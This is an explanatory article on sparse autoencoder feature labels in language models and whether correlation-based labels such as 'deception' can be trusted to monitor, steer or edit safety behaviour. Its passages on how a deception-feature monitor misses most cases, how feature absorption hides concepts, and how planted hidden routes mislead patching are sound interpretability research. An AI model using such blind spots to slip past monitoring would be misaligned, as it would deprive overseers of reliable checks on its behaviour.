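# When feature labels based on correlation can be trusted to steer or edit a model's safety behaviour

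## What is a feature label, and how is it used to steer or edit a model?

A feature label is a short description, such as "deception" or "unsafe code", that researchers attach to a recurring pattern in a language model's internal numbers. Labelling features is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by analysing their internal computation. Researchers usually choose a label by reading the text on which the pattern appears most strongly. Some then strengthen or delete the pattern while the model runs, expecting the model to become more honest, for example, or to write safer code.

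### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. These intermediate numbers are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main list is the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream after a layer as the sum of the old stream, the output of an attention block (which brings in information from other tokens) and the output of a feed-forward block (which works on each position separately). A researcher can change the stream in the same way, by adding a vector to it.

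The individual numbers in that vector mean little on their own, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions nearly at right angles to each other. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and those items are the features.

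The rewriting takes two steps. An encoder measures how strongly each feature is present: it multiplies the activation x by that feature's weights, adds a constant, and sets any negative result to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed vector, fᵢ(x) is the activation strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder direction, scaled to length one. Training penalises the distance between x and x̂ and the total activation strength. The second penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

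Real dictionaries are very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature label could describe.

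As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three features, labelled "bridges", "San Francisco" and "cooking", with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, each encoder constant is −0.2, and b is zero. For the activation x = (3, 1), the encoder computes 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 for "bridges" and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for "San Francisco". For "cooking" it computes −1.8 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −2.8, which becomes 0. The decoder returns 2.8·(1, 0) + 0.8·(0, 1) = (2.8, 0.8). The labels therefore describe the activation as a lot of bridges, some San Francisco and no cooking, leaving (0.2, 0.2) unexplained.

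Each feature thus has an encoder half and a decoder half. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as the detecting part of an SAE and the decoder as the generating part. The evidence for a feature's label comes from the encoder, while steering uses the decoder. Training links the two only through reconstruction quality, and the training objective above does not include what the model goes on to write.

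### What labels are for

In most projects, another language model drafts a feature's label from the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such interpretations rest entirely on activations and, until tested further, are independent of the feature's influence on the model's behaviour. A label therefore summarises correlational evidence, and its wording often shows this. The features that Templeton and colleagues list under deception include "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others" and "References to entities that are deceived", which describe passages of text rather than anything the model does.

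A safety team might put such a label to four uses, and they ask different things of it.

The mildest use of a feature label is monitoring. The team watches the "deception" feature and investigates when it becomes active, without changing the model. The feature has to track the model's own deception without too many misses or false alarms, but it doesn't have to cause anything.

A team can also steer a model during tests to find out what it would do in a different internal state. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do on request, and the model said it had. When they set a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas to twice its highest recorded value, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. A misleading label here leads to a wrong conclusion about the model, but users don't interact with the steered version.

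Steering a deployed model exposes its users to any side effects. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released Llama 3.3 70B through a general-access API with SAE-based steering built in, so that customers could adjust features in a working product.

Finally, a developer can use a feature to make a lasting edit to the model, either by removing the feature's direction from the weights or by letting the feature guide further training, for instance by choosing which examples to train on. The change remains even when the SAE is no longer running, and the developer can't undo it by adjusting the steering strength.

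Every use of a feature label beyond monitoring depends on the causal claim that changing the feature changes the behaviour in its label. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their work had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful.

### How researchers change a feature

The basic steering operation is a single addition, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, apply at every token position, in the prompt as well as in the reply:

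new activation = old activation + c · d

The vector d is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length one, and c is the steering coefficient. A positive c pushes the activation towards the feature and a negative c pushes it away. The strength of the push depends on the size of c relative to the activation, so a coefficient of 10 is strong in Llama-3.1-8B but negligible in Qwen3-1.7B. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average length of the residual stream vector was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore tried coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively, in either direction.

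Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which holds a feature at a chosen strength whatever the input. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed the feature's strength in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. This is equivalent to steering with a coefficient equal to the chosen strength minus the current one, so clamping changes the activation a lot where the feature is absent and not at all where it already has the chosen strength. They expressed strengths as multiples of the feature's maximum in the SAE's training data, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results typically required strengths beyond any the feature reached on ordinary text, while extremes such as 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense. The strength used for steering is therefore often outside the range found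 in the passages on which the feature's label is based.

Other interventions take something away or swap it. Zero-ablation sets a feature's strength to zero. Mean-ablation sets it to its average over some reference texts, so that the feature keeps a typical level but carries no information about the present input. Patching replaces an activation, or one feature's strength, with the value from another run, such as the same prompt with one fact changed. Applied to "bridges" in the toy case, where the activation was (3, 1), the operations give:

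| Intervention on "bridges" | Strength afterwards | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | (3, 1) |
| Steering with c = 5 | 7.8 | (8, 1) |
| Clamping to 5 | 5 | (5.2, 1) |
| Zero-ablation | 0 | (0.2, 1) |
| Mean-ablation, with an average of 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.6, 1) |
| Patching from a run with strength 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.7, 1) |

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures what one feature contributes by running the rest of the model twice, once on the SAE's full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without that feature, and subtracting the outputs. Using the original activation as the baseline instead would count the SAE's own error as part of the feature's effect.

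"Bridges" is easy to edit on its own because its direction is at right angles to that of "San Francisco". The "cooking" direction overlaps with both. Steering it with c = 5 turns (3, 1) into (0, −3), and the encoder then gives "cooking" a value of 2.2 and both other features zero, so adding cooking has also removed bridges and San Francisco. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, since directions in a real model overlap far less. But a dictionary with more features than dimensions cannot have all its directions at right angles, so some spillover is unavoidable.

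### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The example that made labels look like control knobs was a feature in the 34-million-feature SAE that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other monuments. It also activated on pictures of the bridge and on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

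Anthropic put a steered version of Claude online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, if asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic distinguished this method from prompting and fine-tuning, describing it as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It said the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception.

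The demonstration was real evidence for the label, because the label predicted the effects of interventions that had not been used to write it. Templeton and colleagues note that they had interpreted the feature only from contexts where it was active, and then intervened in contexts where it was inactive. Ronge and colleagues later reproduced basic feature steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but found that it was fragile and that results depended on the layer, the strength and the context.

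A bridge is an easy case, however, because the topic of the text and the behaviour to expect are the same. A feature that is active on text about the bridge should produce text about the bridge when forced up, which is easy to check. With deception, the topic and the behaviour can differ. A newspaper report on a swindler is about deception but may be entirely truthful, and a good lie doesn't mention lying. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Forcing up a "deception" feature might produce stories about con men, warnings against fraud, or a false statement to the user, and only the last is what a safety team means by deception. Several such features have failed when researchers tested them. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) also cautions that automated labels capture the topic of the activating text but don't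 necessarily show in which direction the feature pushes the model's output.

There is also some evidence that features tied to stable facts have more regular effects than features tied to operations. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting changes in the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with a simple structure, though even these usually acted along several output directions instead of one. Features tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had diffuse effects. They did not study deception, but deceiving someone looks more like an operation than a fact, since what counts as a lie depends on what is true and what the listener believes. What counts as an "unsafe action" also depends on context, since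 deleting a folder can be routine in one task and disastrous in another.

Side effects also matter more in a safety control than in a demonstration like Golden Gate Claude. That model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which was meant to be funny, but a safety control that disrupted unrelated answers as much would be unusable.

### The central question

Ronge and colleagues use Freiesleben's two-part definition of what it means for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept occurs in the input, and manipulating the part must change the role that the concept plays in the output. A label based on when a feature activates is evidence only for the first condition. Anthropic's researchers saw "no inherent reason" why the contexts that activate a feature should correspond directly to its effect on the output. For example, Zhang and colleagues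 note that a later layer may cancel a strongly active feature.

Templeton and colleagues found, on two prompts, that a feature's activation strength was a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. For one prompt, they gave Claude a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, ablated the active features one at a time, and recorded how far each ablation shifted the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but ranked only 70th by activation strength. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential, so choosing features to edit by activation strength would mostly have missed the most influential ones. Across both prompts, activation strength had a correlation of 0.12 with the effect of ablation, compared with about 0.81 for attribution, a gradient-based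 estimate of that effect. Two prompts are weak evidence for a general figure, and Templeton and colleagues call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked.

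## How are labels made from correlations, and what do their scores measure?

A large SAE has too many features for people to label and check by hand, so researchers automate both tasks. The usual method is based on a 2023 project in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe individual neurons in the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to SAE features and puts the cost of labelling a million of them at about $200.

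### Writing and scoring a label

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. Show another language model some passages that activate the feature and ask it to describe the pattern. In this case Llama 3.1 70B saw 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.
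3. Give the resulting label to a scoring model, together with fresh passages, and measure how well the label lets it predict where the feature is active.

Simulation is the oldest scoring method. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks correctly show where the feature activates. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. For an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

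A label can do well on one test and badly on another. A label that began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but the label was too vague about context for the scorer to pick out the right passages.

All these scores are correlational evidence, so even a perfect one would leave the effect of steering or ablation open.

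### What a high score can hide

Checking a label against the passages that produced it is circular. A capable language model can find something in common among almost any twenty passages, so its label will fit them whether or not it fits the feature's other activations. When Paulo and colleagues labelled the features of an SAE with random, untrained weights and tested the labels on fresh passages, the median label scored only 0.54 on detection, against 0.51 for labels picked at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter design, with separate articles and different language models for writing and scoring the labels. It also includes passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active.

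Fresh passages don't help much if they too come only from the feature's strongest activations. Suppose a collection of a million passages includes 10,000 that involve deception, and a feature labelled "deception" is active on 5,000 passages in all:

| Passages, by activation strength | Number | Involving deception | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| Next strongest | 400 | 304 | 76% |
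| Weaker | 1,500 | 750 | 50% |
| Weakest | 3,000 | 850 | 28% |
| All activating passages | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |

Most of the passages that activate the feature have nothing to do with deception, and the feature is inactive on 8,000 of the 10,000 passages that are about deception. The label would still look nearly perfect to anyone who read only the 100 passages with the strongest activations. A monitor that flagged only those 100 would raise 4 false alarms and miss 9,904 passages about deception. Lowering the threshold to flag any activation would raise 3,000 false alarms and still miss 8,000 passages. Ablating the feature would change the model's activations on the 3,000 unrelated passages but not on the 8,000 passages about deception where the feature is inactive.

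A feature can be active far more widely than its label suggests. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 that was active on 96.67% of tokens, although its label refers to "climate change and its impacts". Paulo and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a language model labelled a feature from the passages that activated it most strongly. The label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, and scored 0.74 on detection. A label written from the whole range of activations also covered "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and scored 0.93. Sampling the whole range usually gives better scores, but it can also obscure the pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, it produced a vague label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54, while the label from the strongest activations scored 0.89.

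A label's score also depends on the mix of test passages. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, although most features are active on less than 0.1% of text. A label that fits 90% of the activating passages and 10% of the non-activating ones scores 0.90. In 100,000 ordinary passages, 100 of which activate the feature, the same label would fit 90 of those and 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) relays the criticism that common scoring methods favour broad labels that cover most of a feature's activations, even when those labels are inaccurate.

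### Gaps from splitting and absorption

Some gaps come from how SAEs divide concepts. A broad feature often splits into narrower ones when researchers train a larger dictionary. According to Ronge and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues saw one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE become two in the next size and eleven in the largest. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words beginning with a capital "L" and a small "l". Such splitting is fairly harmless if anyone monitoring or editing the concept finds all the narrower features.

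Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues examined a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mark words beginning with "S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature specific to "short" was active instead. Ablating this feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but ablation had no significant effect if they first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S". The specific feature had therefore absorbed the general one's role for this word.

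The training objective favours this arrangement because it penalises total feature strength. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept needs both at strength 1, a total of 2. An SAE with one feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature and switches off the general "starts with S" feature for this word.

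Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. It also reports that an absorbed feature's top examples can remain precise, so reading them doesn't reveal the absorption. A general "deception" feature could likewise stay inactive on phishing emails because the dictionary has a separate phishing feature. Ablating the "deception" feature would then have no effect on those emails.

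### Ranking features by contrast, outcome or probe

A team with a particular behaviour in mind often starts from examples of the behaviour and looks for features that go with it. The simplest method compares two sets of prompts. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) scores each feature as follows:

score = (mean activation on target prompts − mean activation on reference prompts) / largest such difference

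Negative differences count as zero. The ranking depends on every way the two sets of prompts differ, including ways the team didn't have in mind. If the target prompts are stories about liars and the reference prompts are encyclopaedia entries, a "fiction" feature with means of 2.0 and 0.4 will outrank a "deception" feature with means of 1.1 and 0.2.

A better reference set narrows down what a feature might be responding to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for the features behind the philosophical tone that small models adopt when someone asks what fascinates them. They compared philosophical answers with two reference sets: recipes and repair instructions, and answers to the same questions that lacked the philosophical vocabulary. They also resampled the answers 500 times to see which features stayed in the top 50, and shuffled the groups 200 times to see how large a difference chance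 would produce. Resampling and shuffling help rule out chance, but they can't rule out a real difference between the groups that is caused by a confound.

Researchers can also rank features by their correlation with an outcome. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mentions a feature for surprise or shock that predicted engagement with news stories and one for food safety that predicted lower restaurant ratings. For a safety team, the outcome might be a human judgement of whether each answer was honest. A third method is to train a probe on the feature activations and keep the features with the largest coefficients, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters. A large coefficient means the feature helps the probe predict the property, but the model may not use the feature for that purpose.

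A selectivity score is circular when it is measured on the same examples used to choose the features. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used 85 prompts to choose its features for contradictory and coherent statements, then charted their selectivity on the same 85. The paper therefore calls them correlational candidates. Some of them also correlated with the overall length of the activation vector, at up to 0.91, so part of their apparent selectivity may have come from differences in that length.

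### Testing labels by intervention

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, were early in separating observational from interventional tests of a label. They tested GPT-4's labels for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, sampled from the top 0.6%, which had simulation scores of at least 0.8. In the observational test, the neurons were active on only 64% of the sentences that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted only 50% of the sentences that activated the neurons. The simulation scores were calculated from just ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. With so few passages, a neuron active only on "2000" could be labelled "years 2000 and 2001" and almost always get a perfect score, because random passages hardly ever contain "2001".

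Huang and colleagues used patching for the interventional test. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If some neurons encode the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers chose neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept and ran such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, patching these neurons worked about as well as patching randomly chosen ones, though number neurons did somewhat better.

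Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by measuring activation on the task's own words, and these did far better than either group. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the target words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Correlation measured on the task itself was therefore a useful guide, and the labels lacked much of that information. However, the experiment used neurons in an old model, and neurons tend to mix concepts more than SAE features do.

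Paulo and colleagues brought the interventional approach to SAE features. Their intervention score measures how much easier it is to guess a label after reading text that the model wrote under steering:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

If a scoring model gives the label "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.001 after the normal text, that pair contributes log 20, or about 3, to the score. Paulo and colleagues compared interventions at a fixed strength because a strong enough intervention forces the same output every time, which makes its effect trivial to describe.

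They then wrote two labels for each of a set of features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, one based on the passages that activated the feature and one based on the effects of steering with it. The activation labels' fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation with the steering labels' intervention scores. Steering with one feature made the model produce words about reputation, though the passages that activated it had no simple description and its detection score was only 0.6. Discarding features with low activation scores may therefore remove some that have clear effects, which is one reason other researchers select features by their influence on the output. The comparison covers only one late layer, where features may affect the choice of the next word unusually directly.

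### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues tested labels on all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. Their example of a feature that behaved as labelled was a layer-18 feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly when a sentence was more closely about coffee. Steering it upwards changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Some abstract features also behaved as labelled, including one for regret and sadness.

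Layer 18 contained four other coffee-related features, whose labels mentioned wine and coffee, coffee experiences, café culture and coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each of the five labels and measured how strongly every feature activated on each list. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. On the list for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", the matching feature scored 0.48 on a normalised scale, while the coffee-experiences feature scored 3.38. The labels were little help in deciding which of the five features to steer.

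Features in layers 6, 19 and 29 all had the label "references to coffee", but they were active at different times and steering them had different effects. The one in layer 29 was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Here the label was wrong, but the activations, read carefully, did predict the effect of steering.

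Whether a feature was active also depended on context. The wine-and-coffee feature was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". The effect of steering depended on its strength. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8, by which point the grammar had begun to fail. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late ones it had little effect.

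Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand, so their results don't show how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who plans to rely on labels for safety.

### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use a fixed dictionary. The researchers trained two copies of a model at Anthropic. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus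 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The verbaliser's texts have already been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian long before the model began to write it, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

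The main risk is that the verbaliser confabulates. Given a passage on Korean history, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They also warn that the verbaliser is a black box and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

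Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training criterion causes the problem, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. For example, the false chronicle's name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims.

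Further training does not reliably reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe confabulation as growing in their work with Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. They curbed it by training on the whole range of activations that a text could describe. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims through other changes to the method, but found that long training can worsen performance on some auditing tasks.

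These texts, like feature labels, need a causal test, and the reconstructor can be used to run one. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser's text suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text's references to rabbits into references to mice, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time.

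## What do ablation, patching and steering establish, and how can they mislead?

A label becomes a causal claim when someone uses it to predict what changing the feature will do. Ablation, steering and patching test different predictions, and a feature can pass one test while failing the others.

### Three tests on a three-unit network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units, and combines them into an output y:

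h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network simply returns its input. Anyone labelling the units by their activity would call both h₁ and h₃ "the input number" and would have nothing to say about h₂, which is always zero. For an input of 5, the normal output is 5, and interventions on single units give these outputs:

| Intervention | On h₁ | On h₂ | On h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation (set to zero) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
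| Steering (add 3) | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Patching from a run with input 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component to produce its usual output. Here it needs only h₃. The unit h₁ has the same label and also correlates perfectly with the input, but removing it doesn't change the output.

Steering tests whether changing a component's activation is enough to change the output. The strongest response comes from h₂, which the network doesn't normally use. Steering h₂ could therefore control the output, but h₂ would be useless for monitoring because it never varies in normal operation. Successful steering doesn't show that the model uses the feature when nobody is steering.

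Successful steering also doesn't show that the chosen direction is the only one that would work. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared three ways of computing a vector that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 would mean the same direction. They then used a gradient-based version of patching between steered and unsteered runs to estimate which connections in the model carried each vector's effect. The connections that carried one vector's effect also carried most of the others' effect, while random sets of connections twice as large carried less than 10%.

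Patching tests whether a component contributes to the difference in output between two runs. Only h₃ does, because h₁ has no influence on the output and h₂ has the same value in both runs. The result depends on which runs are compared. If a researcher patches a "deception" feature from a story about a swindler into a weather report, a change in the output may reflect the change of topic. A better pair would differ only in whether the model is lying.

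### When other components compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unnecessary. Suppose the small network had a fourth, backup unit that stayed at zero while h₃ was working but supplied the input number whenever h₃ was missing. The output would stay at 5 if we ablated either unit alone, and would fall to 0 only if we ablated both.

Language models do something similar. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and might have explained the compensation. The compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of ablating individual attention heads, which are parts of an attention layer, on a million tokens of text. In Pythia-1B, other components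 partly compensated for the loss of many later heads, but a small, noticeable change in the output remained.

Other parts of the model can compensate for an ablated feature, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant. For the same reason, deleting a "deception" feature could leave the model as deceptive as before, even if the feature normally contributes to deception.

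### When an edit leaves the normal range

Researchers use interventions to learn how a model behaves in states it could actually reach. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often push the model outside those states. Strong steering is an obvious case, and the paper cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Patching can do it too, even though every patched value comes from a real run. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. In real models, Grant and colleagues found such departures with patching along average differences, with learned directions and with SAE reconstructions.

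In the small network, h₁ and h₃ are always equal, so patching h₃ alone produces a state, (5, 0, 1), that no input could produce. This departure is harmless because the output ignores h₁. Adding 3 to h₂ also produces an impossible state, but here the output changes through a route that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues call this kind of departure pernicious. They add that an intervention can change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure, so a steered model might pass its tests and behave differently elsewhere.

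If an intervention works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, that is a serious problem for someone explaining how the model normally decides, but may be acceptable to someone who only needs the output to change.

### The interpretability illusion

Makelov and colleagues built their network to show that a patch can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. Suppose a researcher patches an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), instead of a single unit. The hidden state is (5, 0, 5) for input 5 and (1, 0, 1) for input 1. Replacing the first state's component along v with the second's adds (−2, −2, 0), which gives (3, −2, 5). The output is then 2·(−2) + 5 = 1, the same as for input 1.

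h₃ carries the input to the output and still holds 5, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in v. The direction v correlates with the input only because it includes h₁, and it affects the output only because it includes the dormant unit h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them, named a second time, gives something to the other. The model should finish with the other person's name. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with values above 100% meaning that the model on average came to prefer the wrong one:

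| What was patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that doesn't affect later computation (for the residual stream, the part that doesn't affect the three attention heads that matter most for this task). If the model uses a direction, removing this part should not change the effect of patching it, and in the residual stream the effect changed little. In the feed-forward layer, removing it eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, so the effect didn't depend on anything the layer had learned. They argue that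 the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every update at a token position passes through it. This offers some reassurance about SAE features, which researchers often take from the residual stream.

The illusion also matters for lasting edits. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to a layer's weights can replace a fact by activating a dormant route, even if the layer didn't store that fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored it.

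Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They apply the removal test to h₃, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this remainder only moves the output from 5 to 4.2, so h₃ would also fail the test, even though everyone agrees it is genuine.

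This calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. If we rescale it to length one, the patch gives exactly 1, as it does for the mixed direction v. The small network therefore can't show whether the removal test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the network's units artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles.

The objections about GPT-2 are stronger. The feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three such shifts together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts. But in their own tests, they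 too found that the feed-forward layer carries hardly any of the relevant information. The dispute is mainly about what a researcher can conclude from a successful patch.

### How often do patches take the wrong route?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. The researchers could switch the routes off to see which patches relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS readily found the planted routes. For the three more visible kinds of route, 81% to 100% of its successful patches got most of their effect through the planted routes.

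Checking whether the patched activation looked normal did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, patched activations were, if anything, closer to normal when the patch succeeded through a planted route than when it succeeded genuinely. A better test restricted later neurons to their normal ranges and measured how much of the effect remained.

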